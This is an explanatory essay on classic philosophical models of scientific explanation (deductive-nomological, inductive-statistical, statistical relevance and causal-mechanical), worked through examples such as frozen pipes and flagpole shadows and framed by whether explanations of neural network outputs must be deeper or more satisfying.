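# Must an explanation be deeper or more satisfying than the classic models require, and does that standard suit AI?

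## What does it mean to ask for a deeper or more satisfying explanation?

A scientific explanation is an account of why something happened or why some regularity in nature holds. Philosophers have tried for nearly eighty years to say what such an account must contain, and a few of their answers have become classic models. In one, explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the facts of the case. In another, the laws can be statistical, provided they make the event highly probable. In a third, explaining an event means describing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. The philosopher of science James Woodward asked for more in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where he argued that an explanation should let people see how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different.

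In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) attribute to Woodward the requirement that an explanation be "deeper or more satisfying" than those the classic models provide. They reject this requirement as pragmatic. Greater depth or satisfaction may be a good reason to prefer one explanation to another, but its absence is no reason to deny that a phenomenon has an explanation. They apply this argument to the output of an artificial neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, which they hold the classic models already explain.

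The phrase "deeper or more satisfying" combines two ideas. Depth may be a property of the explanation itself, namely how fully it shows what the outcome depends on. Satisfaction is a reaction in the person who receives the explanation, so an objection to requiring satisfaction doesn't necessarily apply to depth.

"Pragmatic" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two meanings. In the usefulness sense, a theory is pragmatic if it ties explanation to general human goals such as prediction and control. In the audience sense, it is pragmatic if what counts as an explanation depends on the interests, beliefs or context of the people who give or receive it. The entry counts Woodward's theory as pragmatic only in the usefulness sense. Satisfaction looks pragmatic in the audience sense. It is much less clear whether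 depth does, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

### The parts of an explanation

Suppose that on a freezing night a copper water pipe bursts beneath a bathroom sink. The statement to be explained ("the pipe beneath the sink burst last night") is the explanandum, and the statements that explain it are the explanans. Both terms come from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which began the modern debate. They insisted that the explanandum is the sentence describing the event, not the event itself. The wording matters because a small change in the sentence can change what an explanation has to supply. The frost may be enough to explain "the pipe burst", but not "the pipe burst in a heated bathroom", where the temperature never fell below freezing.

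The explanans for that second sentence comes from Gordon (1996), *An Investigation into Freezing and Bursting Water Pipes in Residential Construction*, a report on two years of laboratory and field studies at the University of Illinois. Ice first forms somewhere colder, typically on the far side of the wall. The growing ice does no harm while the pipe stays open to the water supply, because the rest of the system takes up the extra volume. Once the ice seals the pipe, water is trapped between the plug and the closed tap. The plug keeps growing, and the pressure rises until the pipe fails at its weakest point, which may well be under the sink. In *Freezing pipes*, Dr. Drang (2026), who used to investigate burst pipes for insurance companies, reproduces the measurements from one of these tests, on a three-quarter-inch copper pipe in an unheated attic. The pressure reached about 4,000 pounds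 per square inch before the pipe bulged and then burst.

Those measurements by themselves are a description. A reader could learn every temperature recorded at the three places along the pipe, the rise in pressure and the sudden drop as the metal gave way without learning why the pressure rose. Most philosophers of explanation accept that a set of claims can be true, precise and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird guidebook, where the entry for a species may describe the bird's appearance accurately without explaining why it looks that way. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished the question "why?" from the question "what?".

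Explaining also differs from justifying, although ordinary English uses "explain" for both. If the owner of the house had turned off the heating before a holiday, a friend might ask her to explain herself, and she might reply that fuel was expensive and the forecast was mild. Her reply defends her decision but doesn't explain why the copper split. The two are easier to confuse with AI. A doctor who asks why a program marked a scan as suspicious may want to know what caused the label, or may want grounds for believing it. If the program had reacted to a stray mark on the film, the mark would have caused the label but would give no reason to trust it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) blurs this distinction by defining a scientific explanation as a kind of justification that rests on causal relationships, domain knowledge or evidence and makes intuitive sense to experts.

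### Four things "better" can mean

One explanation may be better than another because it is truer, deeper, more satisfying or more useful. People often want all four, but the burst pipe example shows how an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others.

The first consideration is whether an explanation is true, and there is evidence against the popular account of why frozen pipes burst. The State of Indiana's *Extreme Cold and Freezing Pipes*, a public advice leaflet, gives that account, saying that water expands as it freezes and puts tremendous pressure on whatever contains it. Readers naturally picture ice swelling against the walls of the pipe until they split. Gordon says this view is common but incorrect. Builder Magazine's *Frozen pipes* (2014), summarizing an Illinois study, reports that ice can burst a pipe this way but rarely does. The most direct evidence against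 this picture comes from John Houk's older experiments, which the Geophysical Institute's *Where Pipes Freeze* describes. Houk wrapped insulation around short sections of otherwise exposed pipe full of water. The pipe always burst under the insulation, and water leaked into the insulation, so the break came where the water was still liquid.

Hempel and Oppenheim required the statements in an explanans to be true, so by their standard such a result means that swelling ice was never the correct explanation of the ordinary burst pipe, however reasonable it once was to believe it. They considered requiring only that the evidence available at the time strongly support the statements. They rejected this weaker rule because an account could then be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next, when new evidence came in.

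A true explanation can still be shallow. Depth here refers to the range of what-if questions an explanation can answer, the kind of question that *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation* (Saatsi and Pexton, 2013) places at the centre of Woodward's theory. "The pipe burst because the water in it froze" is true, but it answers roughly one such question: had the water not frozen, the pipe would have held. Gordon's account answers many more. Had someone left the tap slightly open, the pipe would have survived, because pressure cannot build in a pipe with an open end. Had someone insulated only the stretch beneath the sink, the pipe could still have burst. The physics of ice under pressure answers further questions. Pressure lowers the melting point, so that at about 8,000 pounds per square inch water stays liquid down to nearly −5 °C, according to the Geophysical Institute, while at −21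 °C the pressure can build to 28,000. A pipe strong enough to hold 8,000 pounds per square inch would therefore survive a night at −5 °C but might fail in a harder frost.

The philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) makes a similar point in *Inference to the Best Explanation* with an old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". He remarks that this explanation is very likely to be correct but provides very little understanding. Deeper explanations, in terms of molecular structure and neurophysiology, do not compete with the banal one, so a scientist can accept both. Likewise, someone who learns about the trapped water in the pipe can still believe that the frost was to blame.

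Depth depends partly on truth. The explanation that ice bursts a pipe by swelling against its walls also gives answers to what-if questions, but some of them are wrong. It implies that the pipe should break where the ice is, and Houk's pipes broke elsewhere. Only correct answers make an explanation deeper, so it must be true at least in the parts that produce them.

Unlike depth, satisfaction can vary between readers while the explanation stays the same. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022), a study in the psychology of explanation, treats satisfaction as a feeling that comes with receiving or producing an explanation. It connects that feeling to people's perception that they are learning something, which can be mistaken. The swelling ice explanation is probably popular for this reason. Anyone who has found a split bottle in the freezer can picture it at once, and the question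 seems closed. The relation between pressure and melting point may leave the same person no wiser but delight a physicist.

An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Dr. Drang notes that some people leave a tap dripping on cold nights because they believe that moving water does not freeze. Rivers do freeze, and the dripping tap works because it relieves the pressure, but the false belief still leads people to do the right thing. A deeper explanation is often useful too, because knowing what an outcome depends on helps people change it. Once Gordon had established that water pressure does the damage, he could point to ways of preventing it other than keeping the pipes warm. Woodward's theory is pragmatic in this sense of being useful, but it does not make the behaviour of the pipe depend on anyone's interests.

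Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, makes a related distinction between a "factive" dimension of explanatory power, which concerns how an explanation relates to mind-independent reality, and a "pragmatic" one, which concerns how it relates to the people who use it to gain understanding. Truth clearly falls on the factive side and satisfaction on the pragmatic side. Depth is harder to classify because, although whether a pipe bursts depends on facts about pipes and water, someone still has to decide which of the endless what-if questions are worth answering. An opponent of Woodward could say that this choice brings human interests back in.

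### Why neural networks raise the question

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each point in a breast X-ray, and the output a probability for each of several diagnoses. The network computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed mathematical function and passes the answer to the next layer. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs come closer to the desired ones. Large networks have billions of weights. Developers can read every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic, but people call such systems opaque because doing so does not explain in any familiar terms what the network has learned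 or why it gave one answer rather than another. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its research on the inner workings of language models, introduces the subject by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Opacity can mean at least two things, that there is no explanation or that there is none people can follow, and Erasmus and colleagues think much of the writing on AI confuses the two. They distinguish explainability, understandability and interpretation. A phenomenon is explainable if an explanation of it exists or someone could give one, whatever its quality. The explanation is understandable to a given person if that person can grasp and use it. Interpretation turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand, as when a plumber replaces a table of pressures with the remark that the ice acts like a piston.

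Few researchers on AI observe these distinctions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, finds that they frequently use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" as synonyms for "explainability". Others deliberately tie explanation to its audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, relative to a member of a target group, a context and a goal. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for methods of explaining AI, likewise maintains that recipients' beliefs, expectations and background knowledge shape an explanation. The disagreement with Erasmus and colleagues is substantive. If an explanation must contribute to its reader's understanding, a patient who is given a printout of every weight and multiplication behind an AI's diagnosis, and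 can make nothing of it, has received no explanation. On the view of Erasmus and colleagues, she may have received a complete explanation that she cannot understand.

Deciding between these views requires a clear statement of what the classic models demand, because "deeper" here means deeper than those models require. Depth also needs a more exact definition than the burst pipe example can supply, one that settles which what-if questions count and when one explanation answers more of them than another. We also need to know whether an account that doesn't satisfy its audience can still be an explanation, and whether the feeling of satisfaction is any evidence of truth. For AI, the answers determine what developers owe to people who ask why a network produced its output. If the printout is already an explanation, those people need only help reading it. Otherwise, someone has to say what is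 missing, and whether the gap is in the printout or in the reader's understanding.

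## How do laws and probabilities explain an event?

In the oldest of the classic models, an explanation is an argument. Laws of nature and facts about the case are its premises, and the explanandum is its conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim outlined the model in 1948. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), worked it out at length and called it deductive-nomological (DN), "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". The argument has this form:

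> L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (laws of nature)
>
> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
>
> Therefore: E (the explanandum)

The argument must be valid, meaning that E must be true if the premises are. The premises must be true, and at least one must be a law without which the deduction would fail. Hempel and Oppenheim also required that observation or experiment could test the premises as a whole, but a valid deduction of an observable event already guarantees that.

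Hempel uses an example from the philosopher John Dewey to show why the law must be essential to the deduction. While washing up, Dewey noticed that when he set hot tumblers upside down on a plate, soap bubbles swelled out from under the rims and then shrank back. The statement "the bubbles first expanded and then receded" entails that the bubbles first expanded. This deduction is valid and its premise is true, but it explains nothing. An explanation would mention that the hot glass warmed the cool air trapped in the tumblers, and it would need the gas laws to connect the warming with the expansion.

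Hempel's pendulum gives a simple derivation with numbers. Why does this pendulum take two seconds to complete a full swing? By law, the period t of a simple pendulum depends on its length l and the acceleration of free fall g:

> t = 2π√(l/g)

The pendulum is 100 centimetres long, and near the earth's surface g is about 981 centimetres per second squared. Dividing 100 by 981 gives 0.102. The square root of that is 0.319, and multiplying by 2π gives a period of 2.006 seconds. We couldn't derive the period from the length without the law.

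Anyone who had known the law and the length beforehand could have predicted the period. For Hempel, the point of the argument is to show that the event was to be expected, and understanding the event consists in seeing this. He cites Galileo, who deduced from his laws of motion that a cannon fires farthest with its barrel raised to 45 degrees. Gunners already knew this from practice, but a character in Galileo's dialogue remarks that understanding why it happens is worth far more than hearing it from others or seeing it repeatedly. Galileo also deduced that shots fired at equal angles above and below 45 degrees travel equally far, which perhaps nobody had checked.

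Hempel uses "to be expected" to describe a relation between sentences, not someone's state of mind. The premises support the conclusion to the same degree whether the reader finds the argument thrilling or dull. So although he connects explanation with understanding, he doesn't require an explanation to be satisfying.

Hempel saw depth as an aim of science, but he didn't require much of it in an explanation. When a chunk of ice floating in a beaker melts, the water level stays the same. This is because, by Archimedes' principle, the floating ice weighs as much as the water it displaces, so it melts into that same volume of water. The laws behind this explanation also imply a much narrower law, that whenever ice floats in a glass of water at room temperature, the level stays the same as it melts. Hempel allowed that this narrow law would be enough to explain what happened in the beaker. He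 preferred broader theories because they "deepen" understanding, by tracing many regularities to a few basic laws and by showing where older laws hold only approximately. Newton's theory, for instance, implies that a falling body's acceleration increases very slightly on the way down, whereas Galileo's law makes it constant.

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger was less permissive, as Wesley Salmon reports in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the subject. He thought that if someone asks why a particular live oak keeps its leaves in winter, replying that all live oaks do rejects the question instead of answering it.

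### Laws and accidents

If laws are what make a DN argument explanatory, it matters which true generalisations are laws. If every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald, it follows that Harry Smith, a member, is bald, but his membership doesn't explain his baldness. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, however, helps to explain why a particular sample of oxygen expanded. The two generalisations also differ in what they imply about cases that never arose. The gas law implies that a cylinder of oxygen that stayed cold would have expanded if someone had heated it, but the generalisation about the board gives us no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he joined.

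Hempel accepted this difference but could not use it to define laws, because claims about what would have happened seemed to him to need analysis as much as laws did. He wanted to define laws as regularities that meet some further condition, without relying on ideas such as cause or necessity. Woodward's what-if questions depend on the kind of claim that Hempel would not take for granted.

In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that a fundamental law must be universal in form, unlimited in scope and free of references to particular objects. But they saw that a sentence could meet these conditions without being a law. Suppose a basket happens to contain only red apples at a certain time, and a thing is called "ferple" if it is either an apple in that basket at that time or a sample of ferric oxide. "Everything ferple is red" is then true and universal, and it doesn't mention the basket. To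 exclude such sentences, they allowed only "purely qualitative" terms, whose meaning involves no particular thing or place, but they admitted they could not define these terms precisely.

Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for a law, however precise, don't separate laws from statements that merely happen to be true. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, compares two sentences: no gold sphere has a mass greater than 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. If both are true, both meet all the conditions, but only the one about uranium is a law, because a few kilograms of enriched uranium are enough to start a runaway chain reaction. Only the expense prevents anyone from making the gold sphere. To tell the two apart, we have to know what is physically possible or what would happen if somebody tried to make the spheres, and that requires already knowing the laws. Salmon found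 no way to avoid this circularity, and Hempel himself called the problem of defining laws "highly recalcitrant".

The problem has practical consequences outside physics. Woodward, in *Explanation*, gives the example of Mendel's law of segregation, under which each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists rely on it constantly, although it has known exceptions. Some philosophers call it a law, and others say it explains without being one. Until they agree on what a law is, they cannot settle whether explanations in biology, psychology or economics meet Hempel's requirements.

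### Deductions that do not explain

A flagpole ten metres high stands on level ground, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be 10 ÷ tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. That is a good DN explanation of the shadow. But one can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same law, and hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height of the pole. Bromberger's example tests whether meeting the DN conditions is enough to make a deduction an explanation. The reverse deduction meets them, since it is valid, has true premises and needs the law, so the conditions must be missing something about the direction of explanation.

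Hempel had noticed the same problem with the pendulum, since the law lets us calculate the length from the period as easily as the period from the length. He suggested that people prefer to explain the period by the length because they think they can change the length at will and so control the period. He found this reason questionable, because we can also change the period at will by changing the length, and as long as the pendulum stays in one place neither can change without the other. He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for accepting one argument and rejecting the other. He also did not require the explanatory facts to come before the event, even though this meant that the positions of the sun, earth and moon after an eclipse could explain it.

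His reply works only while the pendulum stays where it is. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum would take nearly five seconds to complete a swing, but its length would not change. Bromberger made a simpler point, that a pendulum at rest has a length but no period. The DN schema cannot represent the fact that the period depends on the length and not the reverse.

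Two other examples concern relevance. In Salmon's example, John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so Jones did not become pregnant. In Henry Kyburg's example, someone casts a spell on a sample of table salt, and the salt dissolves in water, as all hexed salt does. As stated, both arguments meet the requirement that the deduction must need its law, but the pills and the spell have nothing to do with the outcome.

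These generalisations have no exceptions, and they support claims about unobserved cases, such as the claim that another man would not have become pregnant if he had taken the pills. A defender of the DN model might still deny that they are laws, but without a definition of laws, it is hard to give a principled reason for excluding them. Salmon thinks technical changes to the DN model can block such examples, but he finds the problem of relevance more serious when explanations involve probabilities.

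Michael Scriven's inkwell example challenges the idea that an explanation needs a law. You reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the table, and the ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. According to Scriven, "I knocked over the ink" explains the stain completely, and a caveman could have given the same explanation with equal certainty. It contains no law and isn't even an argument. A law might help justify the explanation if somebody challenged it, but the explanation is complete without one.

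Hempel answered that the explanation implies that, in such circumstances, events like the knock generally lead to events like the stain. This implied regularity distinguishes a cause from an event that merely came first. He compared a causal claim whose laws remain vague to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as the location becomes more exact. He also doubted the caveman's certainty, since a caveman who assumed that any opaque liquid stains any cloth would wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug.

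Laws may well connect knocks with spills, but it doesn't follow that the explanation works because it contains a hidden DN argument. Woodward reports the objection that people understand such explanations without any concept of a law or a valid deduction. He adds that a hidden DN argument could not guarantee that the knock was relevant to the stain, because the argument about John Jones has the DN form even though the pills are irrelevant.

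### When the law gives only a probability

Many scientific laws are statistical, and some explanations that use them still fit the DN pattern. Salmon gives the example of a seventeenth-century gambling problem about why a double six is less likely than not in 24 throws of two dice. The chance of missing it on one throw is 35/36, so the chance of missing it every time is (35/36)²⁴, or about 0.51. That leaves about 0.49 for getting it at least once. This is a deduction, but its conclusion is another probability, so nobody can deduce from it whether a particular gambler will throw a double six.

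For single events, Hempel introduced inductive-statistical (IS) explanation. His example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after treatment with penicillin. Let F stand for having the infection and receiving penicillin, G for recovering quickly and b for Jones:

> P(G|F) = r
>
> Fb
>
> Therefore, with probability r: Gb

The first line gives the probability of quick recovery among treated patients, and the second places Jones among them. The premises no longer guarantee the conclusion, so Hempel required r to be close to 1. Like a DN explanation, an IS explanation then shows that the event was to be expected, though only with high probability. Hempel insisted that this probability, too, is a relation between sentences. "Jones will almost certainly recover" is incomplete unless it specifies the evidence that makes his recovery almost certain.

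This leads to a problem that DN explanations don't have. Suppose doctors treat 1,000 infected patients with penicillin. Of these, 950 have an ordinary strain of the bacteria, and 931 of them (98 percent) recover quickly. The other 50 have a resistant strain, and only 5 of them (10 percent) recover quickly. In total, 936 patients recover quickly, so r is 0.936, and Jones's recovery seems well explained. Then a laboratory finds that Jones had the resistant strain. His probability of quick recovery drops to 0.10, and the same form of argument now gives a probability of 0.90 that he would not recover quickly.

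Every premise in both arguments is true. This could not happen with a valid deduction, because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, but a probability can change with each new fact. Using everything we know would not solve the problem, because we usually already know that the event happened, and "Jones recovered" would then be among the premises of an argument meant to explain his recovery.

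Hempel's solution was a weaker rule, the requirement of maximal specificity. If our knowledge places Jones in a narrower class within F, it must also imply that the probability of G in that class is still r. The rule exempts classes where the probability follows from mathematics alone, such as the class of patients who recovered, in which the probability of having recovered is trivially 1. Learning that Jones was born on a Tuesday leaves the probability at 0.936, so the explanation stands. Learning that he had the resistant strain changes it to 0.10, which disqualifies the explanation. If the laboratory had found the ordinary strain, an acceptable explanation would have to use 0.98 instead of 0.936.

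Whether an argument counts as an IS explanation therefore depends on what people know at the time. Hempel accepted this, and Salmon stresses that it goes beyond the familiar point that we may be mistaken about our laws. Even if all the premises are true, the argument can fail to count as an IS explanation because people have learned some other fact. The audience sense of "pragmatic" defined earlier includes dependence on people's beliefs, so the IS model is partly pragmatic in that sense. Anyone who accepts the IS model but rejects a demand for depth because it is pragmatic therefore needs to say why this kind of dependence is harmless.

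### Must the outcome have been likely?

Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated. Scriven argued that the untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis. But according to Salmon, only about 25 percent of people with latent untreated syphilis ever develop paresis, so the correct prediction for any one of them is that they will not. The example tests both the high-probability requirement and Hempel's view that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.

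Hempel replies that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis. If it did, we could explain a man's winning the Irish sweepstakes by saying he had bought a ticket. Similarly, strong ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in some people but not in others, so Hempel says a complete explanation of a patient's cancer would add that the patient was sensitive to radiation. Doctors may have no evidence of the sensitivity except the cancer, but Hempel denies that this makes the explanation circular, because the cancer is evidence for a premise and is not itself a premise.

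This reply is reasonable if there is a hidden factor to find, but it does not help when the outcome is truly random. Physicists usually regard radioactive decay as truly random, with no hidden difference between an atom that decays in the next minute and one that does not. If decay within a minute is very unlikely, the IS model cannot explain the decays that do occur.

Salmon concluded that Hempel should have asked whether a factor changes an event's probability, not whether it makes the event highly probable. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't, so the high probability of recovery doesn't show that the vitamin explains it. Researchers test a treatment by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. Syphilis passes Salmon's test because paresis, though unlikely even among people with untreated syphilis,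 is far less likely in the general population. The lottery ticket also passes, so Hempel's comparison would not have troubled Salmon.

His statistical relevance model turns this idea into a definition. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

> P(B|A.C) ≠ P(B|A)

where the full stop means "and". Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Salt dissolves just as reliably without the spell. Both counterexamples disappear.

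To explain why a particular member of A has B, Salmon required the overall probability of B in A, a division of A into groups with different probabilities of B, and the group to which the individual belongs. The division has to be "homogeneous", meaning that no further factor would change the probability within any group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the model to streptococcus, assuming that penicillin helps only against the ordinary strain. To extend the invented figures, add 1,000 untreated patients, 10 percent of whom recover quickly whichever strain they have:

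| Group | Patients | Quick recoveries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, ordinary strain | 950 | 931 | 0.98 |
| Everyone else | 1,050 | 105 | 0.10 |
| All patients | 2,000 | 1,036 | 0.518 |

If no other factor matters, these two groups are homogeneous, and the explanation of Jones's recovery consists of the three probabilities and the row he belongs to. This explanation isn't an argument, and it doesn't have to make his recovery likely. If he had the resistant strain and recovered anyway, the second row explains his recovery, and it also explains why another patient with that strain did not recover.

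Salmon accepted this consequence, although he knew that many people would find it odd. He thought that when an outcome really is a matter of chance, we understand the unlikely result as well as the likely one, because there is nothing more to know about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility, that a statistical theory explains only why the outcomes have the probabilities they do, and not why a particular outcome occurred. That explanation would be an ordinary deduction, like the one about the dice, and would need no special statistical model.

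### Why probabilities do not settle causes

The flagpole remains a difficulty for Salmon's model because statistical relevance works in both directions. If knowing C changes the probability of B, then knowing B changes the probability of C. Salmon hoped that a more careful look at the probabilities would nevertheless separate causes from mere signs. His example is a barometer whose reading falls before a storm. The reading doesn't explain the storm, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Invented figures for 1,000 days show how the probabilities reflect this:

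| Atmospheric pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | 190 | 152 |
| Falls | Steady | 10 | 8 |
| Steady | Falls | 40 | 2 |
| Steady | Steady | 760 | 38 |

Storms occur on 20 percent of all days but on 67 percent of the days when the reading falls, so the reading, taken alone, looks highly relevant. But once we know that the pressure has fallen, the probability of a storm is 80 percent whatever the barometer shows. By contrast, among days when the reading falls, storms are much more common if the pressure has really fallen. The pressure therefore makes a difference that the reading does not, and Salmon took this as the mark of the real explanation.

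Hempel had considered a similar case. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, appear before the other symptoms of measles, but we would hesitate to say that they explain the fever. He suggested that we hesitate because the spots may not always be followed by measles. A small local injection of the virus, for instance, might produce only the spots. If so, a DN explanation has no strict law to use. This answer would not help with a sign that was always followed by the disease.

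Salmon's answer doesn't depend on exceptions, but Woodward shows that it fails for another reason. If a fall in the barometer reading caused the pressure to fall, and the fall in pressure then caused the storm, the reading would still add nothing once we knew the pressure, and the pressure would still matter once we knew the reading. Every number in the table could be the same, yet the barometer would be a cause of storms, which it is not in our world. More days of observation would not help us distinguish the two causal structures, because both lead to the same pattern of probabilities.

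We could tell these worlds apart by turning the barometer's needle by hand and watching the sky. The record of undisturbed days includes no case in which someone changed the reading. By 1984 Salmon had given up trying to define explanation by statistics alone and had turned to the physical processes that connect a cause with its effect.

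## What does tracing causes and mechanisms add?

A barometer doesn't cause storms, because no physical process runs from its needle to the clouds. Salmon based his causal-mechanical (CM) model of explanation on such processes in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). In this model, we explain an event by showing where it fits in a network of physical processes and their interactions.

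### Marks and shadows

For Salmon, a process is anything that keeps a consistent character as it travels or persists. A flying baseball is a process, and so is its shadow on the grass, but only the ball can transmit a mark. If the bat scuffs the ball, the scuff stays for the rest of the flight. Salmon observes in *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994) that the shadow of a car changes shape when it crosses a signpost but regains its old shape as soon as it has passed. He calls processes that can transmit marks causal processes and the others pseudo-processes.

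He often used the example of a lamp that rotates in the middle of a circular building and throws a spot of light on the wall. If someone puts a red filter in the beam, the light stays red from there to the wall. If someone holds the filter against the wall instead, the spot turns red there but is white again once it moves on. The spot travels so regularly that we could predict each position from the one before, but its earlier positions don't cause the later ones.

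A process transmits a mark if the mark is present at every point along the way without anything renewing it, so transmission involves nothing hidden. Salmon offered this as an answer to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who had looked for a connection between causes and their effects and found none.

A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and both change in ways that last, as when two cars collide and both end up with dents. Two beams of light that cross don't interact in this sense, because each continues unchanged after they cross.

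A CM explanation can trace the processes and interactions that led to an event, which Salmon called the etiological aspect. It can also describe those that make up the event itself, which he called the constitutive aspect. For the pipe beneath the sink, the etiological aspect would cover the growing ice, the trapped water and the rising pressure, while the constitutive aspect would cover how the copper stretched and tore.

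The model also gives a reason for treating the flagpole and its shadow differently. Some of the sunlight strikes the pole, and the rest passes over the top and lands on the ground beyond. The pole's height therefore affects where the light lands, but nothing travels from the shadow to the pole that could affect the pole's height. But Salmon acknowledged that marks distinguish causal processes from pseudo-processes without showing which end of a process comes first, and he left the direction of causation to a separate theory.

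### From marks to conserved quantities

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a problem with the rotating lamp example. Suppose that, a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches a red filter on the wall, someone fits a red lens to the lamp. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, just as if it had transmitted the mark. To exclude such cases, Salmon had to add that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it. Claims like this, about what would have happened, are called counterfactuals. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the theory now relied mainly on counterfactuals and could in principle manage without the processes. Salmon did not welcome this because he, like Hempel, distrusted counterfactuals.

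Even the amended rule wrongly counted some shadows as causal processes. If a low branch dents the roof of a truck, the truck's shadow changes shape at the same moment and keeps its new shape. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, took such cases as a further reason to stop using marks to identify causal processes.

The replacement came from Dowe (1992), who based causation on conserved quantities. These are quantities such as momentum and electric charge, whose total in a closed system doesn't change over time. Salmon revised the proposal twice, and his final version amounts to three definitions:

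- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that transmits some conserved quantity, in an amount other than zero.
- A causal interaction occurs where such paths cross and a conserved quantity passes between them.
- An object transmits a quantity between two points if it has the same amount at both points and everywhere between them, and exchanges none of it on the way.

The third definition deals with the spot on the wall. Energy is present wherever the spot goes, but only because the lamp keeps supplying it. Dowe thought the definition unnecessary because the spot has a size and a speed, but the energy belongs to the wall.

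Conserved quantities also help to distinguish a cause from other things present at the time. Suppose a baseball and a nitrogen molecule from the air hit a window at the same instant, and the window shatters. A 145-gram ball travelling at 30 metres per second has a momentum of about 4.4 kilogram-metres per second. A nitrogen molecule at a typical speed has a momentum of about 2 × 10⁻²³ in the same units. Only the ball has enough momentum to account for the flying glass, so Salmon could say that the ball broke the window without saying what would have happened if it had missed.

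### Chalk and momentum

Momentum is easy to pick out in this example because we already know that it matters. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed in 1995 that the model doesn't supply this knowledge. In his example, as Woodward describes it, a cue stick strikes the cue ball and leaves blue chalk on it. The cue ball then hits the eight ball, which rolls away with some of the chalk. The chalk and the momentum pass along the same continuous processes and through the same collision, so a complete CM account includes both. But only the momentum helps explain how the eight ball moves.

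A textbook explanation would use the masses and speeds of the balls and the law that momentum is conserved. If the balls have equal mass and collide head-on without losing energy, a cue ball travelling at two metres per second stops and the eight ball leaves at two metres per second. If the cue ball had been travelling at three metres per second, the eight ball would have left at three. Removing the chalk would not have changed the eight ball's speed. The model traces what happened, but these comparisons show that the eight ball's speed depends on the cue ball's momentum rather than on the chalk.

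Replacing marks with conserved quantities doesn't remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a billiard ball carries several conserved quantities, including angular momentum and charge, and the definitions don't specify which of them affects a given outcome. The birth control pills that John Jones takes also remain a counterexample, because they dissolve and enter his bloodstream through genuine causal processes.

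Salmon accepted the criticism in 1997. He compared his network of processes to a map of telephone lines, which shows who is connected to whom but not what messages they send. He now held that neither causal processes nor statistical relevance explains anything without the other. For example, air molecules and the players' shouts also reached the window, but windows very seldom break when only these strike them.

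Salmon's other example shows why he still wanted explanations to trace causal processes. A businesswoman finds freshly brewed coffee and a visiting colleague at her office only on mornings when she takes the seven o'clock bus. Her bus ride is statistically relevant to both, but no process connects it with how the coffee was brewed. The real common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before.

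The combination is an improvement, but it may not be enough. Different causal structures can produce the same statistics, and the chalk example shows that a real process can connect two events without being relevant. Salmon himself moved some way towards counterfactuals. He came to treat the claim "the window would not have broken without the ball" as a limiting case of statistical relevance, which controlled experiments can often test. He still rejected theories that judge such claims by people's intuitions about imaginary worlds.

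### Too many molecules

About 24 litres of gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure contain roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules. If the gas expands to twice the volume at the same temperature, its pressure halves. The gas laws predict this in one line, but Salmon seems to have thought that at least the ideal gas law doesn't explain it, because the law traces no continuous processes. For him, the causal processes were the molecules, and nobody can follow that many through all their collisions.

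Physicists explain how a gas behaves by making general assumptions about how its molecules' speeds vary and what forces act when they collide, instead of tracing each molecule. From these assumptions they derive an equation for the gas as a whole. By 1997 Salmon allowed that we can similarly explain the curved path of a spinning baseball by treating its collisions with air molecules statistically. He also said that whether to treat the ball's flight as one process or many depends on practical considerations. The choice of detail therefore depends on the investigator's purposes, though the collisions themselves do not.

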